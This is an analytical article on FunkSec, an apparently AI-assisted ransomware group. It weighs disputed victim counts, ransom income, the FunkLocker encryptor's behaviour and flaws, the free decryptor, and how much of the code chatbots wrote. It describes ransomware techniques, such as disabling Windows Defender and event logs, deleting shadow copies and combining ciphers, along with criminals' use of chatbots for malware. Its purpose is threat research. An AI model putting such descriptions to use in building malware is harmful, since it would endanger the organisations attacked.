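# Check Point Research's report on FunkSec, an AI-assisted ransomware group (2024 to 2025)

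## FunkSec, its claimed victims and the Check Point report

FunkSec was a ransomware group that appeared in late 2024, claimed more victims that December than any other group, and fell silent in March 2025. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. The group drew attention for its long victim list and for signs that a few inexperienced people had used AI to write its tools. Most later accounts of the group start from *FunkSec*, a report that Check Point Research, the research arm of the security company Check Point, published on 10 January 2025, about five weeks after the group began advertising its website.

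### How a ransomware business works

A victim with good backups can restore encrypted files without paying a ransom. Many groups therefore also copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish the copy, a practice called double extortion. According to WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, groups have run leak sites for this purpose since late 2019. These are websites, usually on the Tor network (which conceals where a site is hosted), on which a group names its claimed victims and publishes or sells their data.

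*Take Me Down to Funksec Town* (Price and Spiteri, 2024) describes the usual order of threats. The group first threatens to name the victim. If the victim doesn't pay, it posts proof of the theft, such as screenshots of internal folders or samples of customer records. Sometimes it adds a countdown, and when the time runs out, it releases all the data, either free or for a price.

Many ransomware groups separate the work of writing the software from the work of breaking into companies. In ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS), developers supply the software to other criminals, called affiliates. According to Rapid7's *From Ideology to Financial Gain* (2025), affiliates pay a fee and a percentage of the ransoms they collect. FunkSec presented itself as a RaaS operation.

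Much of what outsiders know about FunkSec's software comes from VirusTotal, a public service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines and shares the files with researchers. Criminals upload their own programs to see whether antivirus products detect them. FunkSec boasted of a result in which only three engines flagged version 1.5 of its encryption program. Check Point Research collected versions of the program and found that most of the uploads had come from Algeria.

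### What Check Point Research reported

The January report opens with five key points:

1. FunkSec emerged in late 2024 and published over 85 victims in December, more than any other ransomware group that month.
2. Its operators appear to have developed malware with AI assistance, which can let even inexperienced people produce and refine advanced tools quickly.
3. Its activities fall somewhere between hacktivism (hacking done to make a political point) and ordinary cybercrime, so its motives are hard to establish.
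4. Many of its leaked datasets are recycled from earlier hacktivist campaigns, which puts their authenticity in doubt.
5. Assessments of ransomware groups often rest on the groups' own claims, and the field needs more objective methods.

The figure of 85 in this list comes from FunkSec's own leak site, the kind of evidence the last point warns against. Check Point Research was open about this. Its report's title calls FunkSec an "alleged" top group, and the introduction warns that the reality may be more modest than the victim numbers suggest. *Meet FunkSec*, Check Point's shorter summary, also questions whether the group's operations succeeded at all. Check Point sells protection against ransomware and promotes its own product at the end of both texts, so it had no commercial reason to make FunkSec look small, which makes the sceptical findings somewhat more credible.

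### From forum posts to silence

Check Point Research traced the name to October 2024, when a user known as Scorpion, or DesertStorm, introduced FunkSec on the hacking forum BreachForums. The user did so with a video of a supposedly leaked call between Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, which was faked with AI. The name is probably a little older, since Price and Spiteri of the threat-intelligence company Cyjax found forum users crediting data breaches to "Funksec group" as early as September. DesertStorm kept posting leaks, most of them unverified or not credited to FunkSec, until the forum banned the account in November. Another user, El_farado, then took over promoting the group.

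Bitdefender's *FunkSec* dates the leak site to late November. By 3 December, a user called Scorpionlord was advertising it on a forum, and it listed 11 victims. Price and Spiteri found that the site's page for ransom demands held only a misspelt "coming soon" notice, and that the site's only tool was a free program for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding.

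FunkSec seems to have added encryption later. In *Decrypted*, an analysis for Gen, which owns the Avast antivirus brand, Zezula (2025) reports that source code for the ransomware reached VirusTotal on 15 December and dates the first known sample of the finished program to 31 December. Zezula infers that the gang began with data theft and extortion alone.

FunkSec opened a forum in January 2025 and announced a partnership with another ransomware group, FSociety. In early February it replaced its marketplace for stolen data with an auction site, FunkBID, and released version 2.0 of its ransomware. According to Bitdefender, it was still only planning a RaaS panel, the control page from which affiliates usually run their attacks.

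New victims became rarer and then stopped. Zezula dates the last known victim to 15 March 2025. The Hacker News' *FunkSec Ransomware Decryptor Released Free to Public After Group Goes Dormant* (2025) gives the date as 18 March. It takes its victim total from *Funksec*, a page on Ransomware.live, a public site that tracks leak sites. The 18 March entry on that page does not describe a victim, and the entry before it is dated 15 March, which probably explains the three-day difference. Why the group stopped is unknown. On 29 July 2025, Gen declared the ransomware dead and released a free decryptor, a program that restores the encrypted files.

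### Who was behind it

Check Point estimated that the group had four members, according to the business magazine Raconteur. Besides Scorpion and El_farado, the January report profiles XTN, whom it links to a "data sorting" service on FunkSec's site, and Blako, whom DesertStorm tagged in posts but who was inactive on the forums. Scorpionlord and El_farado registered accounts on Keybase, a service for linking online identities, on the same day, and Blako registered one a few days later. Check Point Research took the dates as a sign of coordination. The dates are also consistent with one person using several names, so the estimate of four members is uncertain.

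A fifth name, Bjorka, belongs to a known Indonesian hacktivist. A user with that name reposted FunkSec leaks, and a Telegram channel claimed some of the group's operations under the label "Bjorkanism Ransomware (FunkSec)". Nothing on Bjorka's official platforms supported the claim, and Check Point Research suspected that someone was impersonating Bjorka or that Bjorka had at most a loose tie to FunkSec.

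FunkSec named the United States and India as targets and aligned itself with the "Free Palestine" movement, but Sergey Shykevich, who leads threat intelligence at Check Point, told Raconteur that money was the group's main motive. Rapid7 groups FunkSec with KillSec and GhostSec, two other hacktivist groups that moved into ransomware, and finds that all three lacked the sophistication of established gangs such as Cl0p and LockBit.

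The argument that FunkSec's members were beginners is based largely on their own posts. El_farado asked forum users, "What do hackers do with leaked data?" Bitdefender found that in November 2024 a user of the same name wanted to learn how to break into systems and databases and did not know where to start. Within weeks, El_farado was the public face of a group that claimed dozens of victims.

DesertStorm's YouTube profile gave Russia as a location, and the link to the video pointed to Brazil. DesertStorm then posted screenshots that revealed a location in Algeria and a keyboard set to French. XTN publicly pointed out the mistake, but DesertStorm did not remove the images.

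Check Point Research also noted that FunkSec borrowed the names of defunct hacktivist groups. A ransom note almost identical to FunkSec's own carried the name Ghost Algéria. FunkSec also called Cyb3r Fl00d its "old group" and displayed a screenshot of a website Cyb3r Fl00d had defaced. The researchers read this as an attempt to gain credibility from better-known names. Bitdefender, however, reported that FunkSec's early code shares properties with Ghost Algeria's malware, so the name may reflect a real shared past. Either way, the names are weak evidence about the group's skill. The forum questions are much better evidence, but they concern El_farado, who promoted the group, and nobody has shown that El_farado wrote its software.

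Although some observers thought the group inept, Price and Spiteri credited it with "significant technical capability" on 3 December, citing a working Tor site, a DDoS tool and ransomware that it had possibly built itself. No one yet had a sample of that ransomware to examine. Shykevich later judged that the ransomware worked and that many of the victims were real. His view is harder to dismiss because Check Point had analysed the software by then.

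### How many victims?

When a ransomware group posts an organisation's name on its leak site, a tracking service logs the name and the date, and analysts add up the entries at the end of the month. Nobody has to contact the organisation, and the count can be too low or too high. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google's threat-intelligence group, reports that gangs typically post only the victims who refused to negotiate or broke off negotiations, so the ones who paid quickly are missing. It also describes gangs inventing claims, exaggerating them and reposting old ones.

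Published counts of FunkSec's claimed victims range from 85 to 172. Among the security companies, NCC Group (2025), a British firm that publishes monthly ransomware statistics, reported the highest figure for December alone. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Profile* (2025) gave a running total in late January.

| Source | Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point Research | over 85 | December 2024 | victims published on the leak site |
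| NCC Group | 103 | December 2024 | "attacks" |
| SOCRadar | 129 | to late January 2025 | claimed victims |
| Bitdefender | over 120 | to February 2025 | "affected organizations" |
| Zezula, for Gen | 113 | the group's whole life | victims counted from the leak site |
| Ransomware.live | 172 | 4 December 2024 to 18 March 2025 | dated leak-site entries |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Of the 172 entries on Ransomware.live, 104 are dated December, 35 January, 24 February and 9 March. NCC Group's December figure differs from the tracker's by at most one, and NCC Group (2025) also reported 35 attacks for January, which put FunkSec in sixth place. Both almost certainly count the same posts, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the attacks happened.

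Gen's total is lower than counts made months earlier, probably because FunkSec had removed entries from its site. In a notice that SOCRadar reproduced, the group announced that "we unlisted most of breachs", and Bitdefender saw posts from December disappear. Trackers keep entries that the group deletes, but a later count from the site itself would miss them. Zezula gives no date for Gen's count, so this explanation remains a guess.

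The tracker's larger count has more obvious errors. It lists at least six organisations twice, including the airline EgyptAir, the Paraguayan company Kurosu and Gervetusa, which sells veterinary equipment. One of the 172 "victims", dated 7 December, is FunkLocker, the name of FunkSec's own encryptor. The site's automatically generated description calls it "a dynamic company specializing in innovative storage solutions".

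Removing duplicates would still leave well over a hundred names, but a larger doubt is whether FunkSec had itself attacked all of those organisations. Check Point Research found that FunkSec had reused data from earlier hacktivist leaks. It wrote of "many" such datasets in the report's key points but "some instances" in the body, and gave no count or list. Bitdefender similarly concluded that established ransomware groups had already attacked numerous FunkSec victims, and that FunkSec had acquired the leaked data and threatened to distribute it again. Bitdefender therefore judged that FunkSec's ransomware had probably hit far fewer organisations than the 80 or more the group claimed in December.

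The dates also support this. Of the 104 entries for December, 100 are dated before the day the first known sample of the finished ransomware appeared on VirusTotal. FunkSec may have had a working version before then, so the dates do not prove that no encryption took place, but they fit Zezula's view that the group started with data theft alone. Ransomware.live also gives estimated attack dates for four entries. All four fall before the leak site opened, and the average gap between attack and listing is about 360 days. Old data would produce this pattern, but four entries are very few, and the page does not explain how it estimated the dates.

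Even the thefts that were new may have been small. Sadayappan and colleagues confirm that FunkSec ran the busiest leak site from December 2024 to January 2025, but add that many of the incidents appeared to be lower-impact ones in which the attackers compromised a website and used the data for extortion. Stealing a customer database from a poorly maintained website is a crime with victims, but it does not stop a company from working, as encrypting its internal network can. The tracker's list for 30 and 31 December contains seven government bodies, from Vietnam's health ministry to Abu Dhabi's civil defence authority. Breaking into seven government networks in two days would be extraordinary for a team of about four, so raids on public websites or reused data seem more likely.

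At least one listing seems to have involved no theft. After Recorded Future News covered the group's emergence, FunkSec put the news organisation and one of its reporters on the leak site without claiming to have stolen anything from them, according to *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware* in The Record, the organisation's own outlet. Few other victims confirmed an attack. The Record's *New amateurish ransomware group FunkSec using AI to develop malware*, published in January 2025, mentions a travel booking company, an energy management service and a seller of household appliances, none of which had publicly confirmed one. Companies often don't disclose break-ins, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that FunkSec's claims were false.

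FunkSec's claims also affected the statistics for ransomware as a whole. NCC Group reported 574 attacks in December 2024, up from 565 in November and the most in any month since its records began in 2021. FunkSec supplied 18% of the December total. If ten of its 103 claims were duplicates or recycled data, December would have fallen below November and set no record, assuming the other groups' numbers were accurate, which is doubtful. Bitdefender's *Claimed Twice* (2026) documents a more extreme case. A group called 0APT, which a rival exposed as a fake, accounted for 549 claims in the first quarter of 2026. Including them turned a year-on-year fall in ransomware of about 6% into a rise of about 15%.

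The same stolen data can also appear in the totals under more than one group's name. In January 2025, a group called Babuk 2, which Bitdefender links to the Bjorka persona, listed victims that FunkSec and LockBit had already claimed. NCC Group ranked Babuk 2 second in the world that month.

### The money

Check Point Research reported that FunkSec demanded ransoms as low as $10,000, roughly a tenth of a bitcoin at the time. Sadayappan and colleagues cite a survey by the security firm Sophos in which the average ransom demand was $2 million in 2024. Shykevich told Raconteur that FunkSec's approach was "spray-and-pray", meaning that it made many small demands instead of a few large ones. But Bitdefender also recorded a price of $500,000 for the decryptor alone and a $1 million ransom for decrypting network devices. It suggested that FunkSec changed its rates because victims kept refusing to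 pay.

FunkSec also sold databases on FunkBID for between $100 and $1,000 and took a cut of other sellers' auctions. Premium membership of the forum cost $100 and included a tool for building ransomware and a 20% share of FunkSec's sales. At one point the group offered the ransomware itself for $1,000. These are hobbyist prices, consistent with a group that held a lot of second-hand data and had trouble collecting ransoms.

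Only one trace of FunkSec's income has come to light. In *FunkSec's FunkLocker*, Eldritch ran a sample of the ransomware for the malware-analysis company ANY.RUN and looked up the bitcoin address in its ransom note. The address had handled a few transactions worth about $3,000 in total, less than a third of the smallest ransom that Check Point reported. Careful groups give each victim a separate address so that they can tell who has paid; Eldritch thought that FunkSec either shared this one among several victims or had left a default in place. Other samples may carry other addresses, and the wallet may not include what the group earned from auctions and memberships. FunkSec therefore earned at least about $3,000, and nobody has published an upper estimate.

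## How the ransomware worked and where it failed

FunkLocker, FunkSec's encryptor, is a Windows program written in Rust. Several analysts examined samples of it in 2025. They agree on most of what it did but disagree on how well it worked.

### From the first check to the ransom note

The program first checks whether it has administrator rights, which it needs to change security settings. If it lacks them, it tries to restart itself with them. Check Point Research found that it then turns off real-time protection in Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, and disables two Windows event logs that investigators would use to reconstruct the attack. It also deletes shadow copies, which are snapshots that Windows can use to restore earlier versions of files.

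Next, it stops a fixed list of other programs and background services. Ransomware commonly does this because it can have trouble encrypting a file that another program is using. The list that Check Point Research published has 19 programs and 31 services. It is an odd selection for an attack on a company, because it includes Spotify and the games platform Steam but not Word, Excel or any database server. Sanchez, an analyst at the security company Trend Micro, examined a sample with a different list, which does include Word and Excel. That list also includes "system32.exe", although System32 is a Windows folder, not a program.

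FunkLocker then tries every drive letter from A to Z and goes through the folders on each drive it finds. It writes an encrypted copy of each file with the extension .funksec and deletes the original. It also leaves an emoji-filled ransom note that explains how to buy bitcoin. According to Malware Analysis Space's *FunkSec Ransomware and Rust Reverse Analysis* (2025), a blog post by an independent analyst, the note also gives an estimated data recovery time.

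The analysts contradict one another about which files the program encrypts. Zezula lists 114 file types and writes that the program encrypts everything except these. Pasca (2025) examined version 1.5 for a malware-analysis service in *Hybrid Analysis Deep Dive Into Allegedly AI-Generated FunkSec Ransomware*, and lists file types as the targets. Sanchez also lists file types as the targets, and that list contains Zezula's 114 types plus the image format PNG.

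Pasca and Sanchez are almost certainly right. The list includes Word documents, spreadsheets, databases and backups, and ransomware that skipped those files would give victims little reason to pay. It also includes program files, so an attack could break installed software. Most ordinary photographs would have survived because JPEG is not on the list.

### Two ways of encrypting

The source file uploaded to VirusTotal on 15 December 2024 was a simpler prototype. It encrypted only the C: drive, turned the desktop background black and combined two ciphers, RSA and AES. AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. With RSA, anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt.

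Ransomware often combines symmetric and public-key encryption. The program encrypts the files with AES, which is fast, and then encrypts the AES key with the attacker's public key. Only the attacker has the private key, so nothing left on the victim's machine can unlock the files.

SentinelOne's *FunkLocker Ransomware* describes in more detail a version that uses RSA and AES, probably this prototype or a similar build. It says the program creates the private key on the victim's own machine, where the victim might be able to recover it. It also says the program applies RSA to the encrypted file data instead of to the AES key, although RSA is far too slow for large amounts of data. If the description is accurate, the developer used the standard components without understanding what each was for.

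The later compiled samples use a different cipher, which Check Point Research identifies as ChaCha20, Zezula as ChaCha20 with Poly1305, and Pasca as XChaCha20. These descriptions are compatible. Check Point Research and Zezula both traced the encryption to orion, a ready-made Rust library. According to orion's documentation, its standard function encrypts with XChaCha20, a variant of ChaCha20 with a longer nonce (a number that must never repeat with the same key), and adds a Poly1305 tag, a short code that reveals tampering. Using an established library is sensible because people who write their own encryption code tend to make mistakes.

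FunkLocker used the library wastefully, though. Zezula found that it splits each file into 128-byte blocks and adds 48 bytes to each one. This makes the encrypted file about 37.5% larger than the original. If FunkLocker used orion's standard function, 24 of the 48 bytes are the nonce and 16 are the tag. The other eight may record the length of the block. Encrypting the whole file in one call to that function would have added only 40 bytes in total.

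### Versions and a low detection score

Bitdefender lists version 1, an intermediate version, version 1.5 and version 2.0. SentinelOne reproduces a ransom note from version 1.2, which may be the intermediate one. FunkSec released some versions only days apart. The first known compiled sample dates from 31 December, and by 10 January Check Point Research was describing version 1.5 as the latest.

Version 2.0 followed in February. Scorpion advertised it as harder to detect and analyse, but Pasca's study of 3 March examined version 1.5, so it can't be used to check that claim. Eldritch adds that FunkSec, unlike LockBit, did not number its builds consistently, which makes it hard to put samples in order.

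FunkSec boasted that only three antivirus engines flagged version 1.5 of its ransomware, and Check Point Research confirmed that this was true when the file was uploaded to VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, the service uses over 70 scanners, so roughly 95% of them missed the file.

That result shows that most engines did not recognise the program when it was new, but the products that use those engines might still have stopped FunkLocker on a real computer. VirusTotal warns that antivirus companies often configure the engines they supply to the service differently from the products they sell. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) adds that security products can also assess a file by where it came from, and that what matters is whether they stop it from doing harm. Switching off Defender and the event logs is also very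 conspicuous behaviour, and the Hybrid Analysis service listed the changes to the logs among its signs of malice.

A low score is also temporary, because VirusTotal shares its results with antivirus companies, which use them to improve their products. Uploading FunkLocker to check its score therefore helped those companies detect it. Trend Micro received its first sample on 6 January and had a detection rule by 10 January, according to Sanchez.

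### The faults

The program's repetition struck Check Point Research most. The routine that goes through folders and encrypts files is called from five places, whereas typical ransomware would call it once. The routine that disables security features appears twice in a row. Some of the repeated code contains a different fixed text each time, and one of these texts, "ransomware password" followed by 123, looks like a leftover test password.

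The author's own code must have contained several of these calls, because a compiler does not make up new passwords. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a finished program, can cause other kinds of repetition. In *Inside Akira Ransomware's Rust Experiment* (2024), Check Point Research showed how it can copy library code into a program several layers deep, turning one harmless-looking line into a mass of nearly unreadable instructions. Bitdefender took the repetition in FunkSec's program as a sign that nobody had tested it thoroughly. The repetition probably did little damage to FunkSec's business. The original files are gone after one pass, and .funksec is not on the list of targets, so a second pass would find little to encrypt.

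Pasca found a much more serious fault in version 1.5, which doesn't encrypt anything if it fails to download a desktop background from the image-sharing site Imgur. A company that happened to block Imgur on its network would have been protected from encryption by this version, and Imgur could have disabled every copy by removing the picture. Malware Analysis Space could still download the picture on 22 January 2025, but the address no longer worked by the time Sanchez wrote the Trend Micro entry.

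The same version tries to connect to several local network addresses that would normally reach nothing on a victim's network. Pasca took these addresses as a sign that the program was still in development. The program also copies itself to every drive and reports each copy as "Copied to USB", without checking whether the drive is a USB stick.

Eldritch ran a sample of FunkLocker in ANY.RUN's sandbox, an isolated computer for observing malware, and found that it stops the Windows component that displays parts of the desktop, which turns the screen black. The ransom note is on the desktop, so the victim probably can't read it without restarting the computer, and Eldritch doubted that the computer would always restart. FunkLocker also produced a string of errors by trying to stop software that wasn't running and services that other services depended on.

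Zezula made the harshest assessment, writing that samples of the ransomware "mostly fail to work". Zezula did not give the number of samples or a failure rate, and mentioned only one possible cause, which was that some samples depend on a picture from Imgur.

### A dispute about quality

*Inside FunkSec* (2025), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, takes a much more favourable view, crediting the group with a "sophisticated technical architecture". Kaspersky's researchers were impressed that one program, FunkLocker, could encrypt files, steal data and clean up after itself, when other groups often need several tools. They also found that FunkLocker encrypted files by default and stole data only when run with a password.

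Analysts examined different samples, which explains part of the gap. Eldritch saw no contact with a remote server, and neither Check Point Research nor Pasca describes data theft by the encryptor. But SentinelOne reports that FunkSec offered its affiliates builds with their own password key, so Kaspersky may have had one of those. The two lists of programs that the ransomware stops also show that analysts had different builds. Some builds will not run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind analysts use, but the one Eldritch tested did.

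Whether the ransomware worked may have depended as much on the date of the test as on the build. Check Point's Shykevich told Infosecurity Magazine in February 2025 that it was "not very sophisticated" and reused code from other ransomware, but added, "we tested the ransomware and it works". In July, Zezula reported that it did not work. They could both be right about the same program, because a copy of version 1.5 that encrypted files in January would have done nothing once the picture had disappeared from Imgur.

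This can't be the whole explanation, because some builds kept working. The sample Eldritch ran, which turned up in late July, did encrypt the files. Its digital fingerprint matches the only sample Zezula lists and one in Check Point Research's January report.

Different samples don't explain why Kaspersky called the ransomware "sophisticated" either. Kaspersky itself found functions that the program never uses, unfinished placeholders and commands for the wrong operating system, which it took as signs of AI-written code. It praised the number of features, whereas the other analysts questioned whether those features worked reliably. An unreliable encryptor is still dangerous to a victim if it works once. But the faults also worked against FunkSec, because a failed download meant no encryption and a black screen could hide the ransom demand. A more experienced developer would probably have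 found both problems by running the program on a few ordinary computers.

### The free decryptor

SentinelOne reports that FunkSec disguised version 1.5 of its ransomware as a free copy of Avast's paid antivirus product. Avast later released a tool to recover the encrypted files. In the *Gen Q2/2025 Threat Report* (2025), Avast's parent company, Gen Digital, says it tracked the ransomware for several months, found a flaw in its encryption and worked quietly with law enforcement to help victims recover their files. Secrecy made sense while FunkSec was active, because an announcement would have prompted the group to look for the flaw and fix it.

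Avast said it helped "dozens" of victims in this period in *AI Meets Ransomware, The New Cyber Threat*, a promotional article on the New Zealand news site Scoop. If accurate, this is the best evidence that FunkLocker encrypted real victims' files, even if it failed elsewhere.

Gen made the tool public in July 2025, after the group had fallen silent. According to The Record, Europol's cybercrime centre also shared it through No More Ransom, a collection of free decryptors. No More Ransom's *How to use the FunkSec ransomware decryptor* explains how to choose the drives or folders to restore. The tool can back up the encrypted files first. The Hacker News also advised making a backup, in case the recovery was incomplete or damaged a file.

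Gen has not explained which flaw the tool uses. Eldritch suspected that FunkLocker's keys were either fixed in the program or derived from information on the victim's computer. Check Point Research and Pasca instead describe a program that gets random numbers from Windows and uses them as keys. Nobody could realistically guess such a key. A repeated nonce, a classic mistake with this type of cipher, is also unlikely if FunkLocker used orion's standard function, which generates a new one automatically.

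The two accounts may concern different builds, and the fixed passwords in the repeated code are consistent with Eldritch's suspicion. But random keys can also be badly protected. To sell decryption, FunkSec needed a way to get each victim's key. The sample that Eldritch ran never contacted a server, so any random key had to stay on the victim's computer. The safe way to leave it there is to encrypt it with the attacker's public key. Check Point Research, Pasca and Zezula do not describe this step in the later samples.

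Bitdefender reports that FunkSec asked victims on its support page to send one encrypted file, which the group would decrypt and return as a sample. If FunkSec could do this, either the file contained the key in some form or the group already had it. An unprotected key inside the file, or one key used for many victims, would have given Gen's researchers a way to decrypt files.

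## The evidence that AI helped write the tools

Check Point Research gave three paragraphs of its January report to FunkSec's use of AI, and hedged most of its claims there. It wrote that the members "appear" to have used AI extensively, and that a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write prose and code, "likely" produced the comments in their scripts. It added that the ransomware's source code "may" have had similar help. Check Point dropped the hedges in other parts of the report. It called the group "powered by AI" in the title and said without qualification in the closing summary that the encryptor has "AI-assisted elements". Security Affairs kept the word "likely" in its article, but its headline said the ransomware "was developed using AI tools".

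Press coverage also merged three claims that need different evidence:

- FunkSec used AI for something.
- AI helped write the encryptor.
- AI wrote most of the encryptor.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists an allegation that FunkSec used chatbots from a platform called Miniapps to develop its ransomware operations. Check Point Research had reported that FunkSec released a chatbot on Miniapps and that AI had probably helped with the group's code, but it did not say that this chatbot had written any of it.

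### What Check Point Research saw

| What Check Point Research saw | What it supports | Other explanations and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive comments in "perfect English" in the published scripts, while the group's English elsewhere was very basic | An LLM probably helped write the scripts | Copied code, translated comments or a more fluent author |
| Similar comments in the ransomware's Rust source file | An LLM may have helped write the prototype encryptor | The same, and the file is not the finished program |
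| Posts containing an AI's description of the ransomware | The group showed its ransomware to a chatbot | A chatbot can describe code that a person wrote by hand |
| A chatbot for criminal use, built on Miniapps | The group set up an AI product | Nothing connects the chatbot to the encryptor |
| A faked recording of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu | Someone in the group used AI to fake speech | Faking a recording requires no programming |

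The last three rows are good evidence that FunkSec used AI, but they have little bearing on who wrote the encryptor. FunkSec presented the posts as a link between AI and the development of its ransomware. Check Point Research thought the group had probably given an AI agent the source code and copied the answer onto its site. SC Media's *FunkSec ransomware chases notoriety with AI-assisted code* describes the posts as ChatGPT summaries and suggests that the group uploaded the finished program. In both accounts, the AI described code that already existed.

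The chatbot looks more like publicity than a programmer's tool. Cyber Daily's *Inside FunkSec, the self-taught hackers supported by AI code* (2025) reports that it was called Scorpion and that its suggested questions included "How do you plan a digital heist?" Miniapps lets people create chatbots without building their own model, often with fewer restrictions than ChatGPT.

### The comments

The evidence that AI helped write the code itself therefore comes mainly from the comments, the notes programmers leave in source code for human readers. FunkSec's public notices were in broken English, and El_farado wrote on a forum, "I wanna learn hacking website and databases". The comments are long and faultless, which people who write like this do not usually manage.

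FunkSec might have copied the comments, however, since a script taken from a public code-sharing site normally includes them. Bitdefender notes that new ransomware groups often start from leaked ransomware or open-source code, and Shykevich says FunkSec's own program reused code from other ransomware.

Translation is a less convincing explanation. DesertStorm had a French keyboard, and a French speaker could have put the code comments through a translator. But someone who translated code comments would probably have translated public announcements too.

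Someone other than the writer of the posts may also have written the code comments. A forum moderator called Sentap wrote posts that reminded Bitdefender of an American from the South, so not everyone around FunkSec wrote poor English. But Sentap's known posts on the forum date from January 2025 or later, and the Rust source file reached VirusTotal in December 2024.

Bitdefender compared the comments in the ransomware code with those in FunkSec's DDoS script and password generator, and took their similarity as further evidence of AI. Code copied from several unrelated projects would normally have several styles of comment. A single style across programs in Python and Rust suggests a single author, which for this group is more likely to be an LLM than an unknown programmer with excellent English. Bitdefender did not publish the comments side by side, so readers have to trust its judgement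 of how similar they are.

Even if an LLM wrote the comments, they are evidence only about the prototype. A compiler discards comments, so the finished versions of FunkLocker do not contain any. The prototype had only some of the finished program's functions and used different encryption, so someone rewrote at least the encryption later. AI may well have helped with the rewriting too, but the comments can't show that.

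### What later analysts added

Bitdefender treated the repeated routines in FunkLocker as a sign of AI use, arguing that they fit a group that had AI create code and then failed to test it. Check Point Research described the routines in its technical analysis, separately from the evidence of AI use, and did not call them a sign of AI. Cyber Daily attributed the repetition to design or inexperience. Pasting the same chatbot answer into several places would cause it, but so would a beginner copying a block of code instead of reusing it properly.

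In July 2025, Kaspersky described several oddities in the code as signs of AI, and the unfinished placeholders are the most convincing. One comment read "placeholder for actual check". Chatbots often leave such gaps for the user to fill, and a programmer who understood the code would probably have filled this one or removed the note. Kaspersky doesn't say which file contained the comment, but it was probably the prototype or one of the scripts, because compiled programs have no comments. The commands for the wrong operating system and the unused functions suggest that someone assembled the code from fragments, which could have come from a chatbot or a programming forum.

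Kaspersky concluded that "many parts" of the code seemed to be automatically generated. Of the companies that examined the malware, it came closest to saying that AI wrote most of it, but it gave no proportion. Kaspersky also argued that the group's strategy of many attacks and low ransoms underscored its use of AI. Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security news site, repeated the argument, writing that the number of attacks indicated AI. This is a poor inference, because many of FunkSec's claims involved recycled data or raids on websites, and charging a low price doesn't require AI.

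FunkLocker carries out its tasks by calling one Windows tool or short command after another. Eldritch thought this behaviour suggested a developer who asked an AI for a snippet, pasted it in and moved on to the next. Beginners did the same with search engines before chatbots existed. Eldritch also wrote that the list of services to stop looked as if someone had studied them individually, which points away from AI.

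Pasca was more cautious, calling the ransomware "allegedly" AI-generated and treating its oddities as signs of unfinished work. Pasca also cites Check Point Research, and Zezula attributes the claim of AI help to unnamed "sources", so the number of companies repeating the claim makes the evidence look broader than it is.

### What FunkSec's members said

Better evidence that AI helped with the encryptor came from its developer and does not appear in Check Point Research's written report. Shykevich told Raconteur that the ransomware's architect had spoken to Check Point's researchers and admitted using generative AI. "They told us they're a developer and not a coder," Shykevich said, meaning that the person understood how programming works but relied on AI and other people to create the malware. Shykevich added that the code's organisation also suggested AI use.

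*AI Deep Dive Part 3*, an article by the cybersecurity company Arete, describes an interview in which FunkSec's leader similarly said that the group's members supplied the high-level ideas and AI acted as the programmer. The leader and the architect may be the same person, so the two statements may not be independent. Taken literally, the leader's statement means that AI wrote most of the code.

That leader credited a tool called WormGPT, which Arete accepted as FunkSec's own. Outpost24, another security company, could not confirm in its *Threat Context monthly* (2025) that FunkSec had developed the tool, and noted that a similar one with the same name had been available since July 2023. FunkSec made its public chatbot on a ready-made platform, so it probably did not train a model from scratch. Bitdefender found that the group had also mentioned something called ReactGPT beside updates about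 early versions of the ransomware, and that paying forum members got access to a "ChatGPT tool". Neither detail shows what these products contributed to the encryptor.

A criminal group's claims about using AI deserve some skepticism. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found criminals claiming to use AI to develop malware and tools, but noted that many of the claims had not been validated. FunkSec had a reason to exaggerate, because AI attracted attention and the group wanted customers. According to Rapid7, the group "proudly promotes itself" as an AI-driven ransomware group.

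Sentap, by contrast, mocked the idea that the ransomware had been "whipped up by AI" in a January 2025 forum post titled "Clarification Regarding Recent Events". Sentap moderated the forum and helped run the auction site, but nothing published identifies Sentap as a developer. A group that sells ransomware also has a reason to deny that a chatbot made it, because buyers may not want to pay for something they could get from a chatbot themselves. Sentap may also have been denying only that AI wrote the whole program, not that it helped with parts of it.

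The only figure for FunkSec's AI use comes from Zezula, who wrote in July 2025 that the ransomware's authors "emphasize that AI contributes to only about 20% of their operations". Zezula doesn't say where or when they said this. The figure may come from research claiming that AI partly wrote the ransomware, which The Record notes is linked in Gen's post. It may also come from the interview with FunkSec's leader, although Arete's description of the interview doesn't mention it.

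Wherever the number came from, it doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote. It refers to "operations", and Zezula says the group used AI to make tools and phishing templates (text for deceptive emails). If AI accounted for a fifth of everything the group did, it could have written nearly all of the encryptor or almost none of it. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *AI gives cyber criminals new tools in evolving ransomware threat* (2025) reports that Gen's Avast team believes the core ransomware was "not entirely built by AI", which rules out only that AI wrote all of it.

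The architect's admission, the comments and the placeholder together make it probable that AI helped write the encryptor. The claim that AI wrote most of it rests on the leader's boast and Kaspersky's phrase "many parts", neither of which is backed by a measurement.

### How reliably can anyone recognise AI-written code?

None of these analysts reports running software designed to detect AI-written code. Studies from 2026 suggest that such software often misses AI-written code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, tested their own detector on 11,773 files that LLMs had written or altered and 2,541 files by humans. When set to wrongly flag 1% of the human files, their best version caught about 48% of the AI-involved files, averaged over six kinds of test. Six older statistical methods, most of which assume that AI-written code is unusually predictable, each caught less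 than 1%.

Xu and colleagues also tested the detector on 19,445 human-written files from repositories created before 2022, and its false alarm rate was between 0.55% and 0.81%. A detector that catches 48% of AI-involved files and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones is about 48 times as likely to flag an AI-involved file as a human-written one. A positive result for FunkSec's source file would therefore be strong evidence of AI involvement, if malware resembles the code in the tests. A negative result would mean little, because the detector misses about half of AI-involved files.

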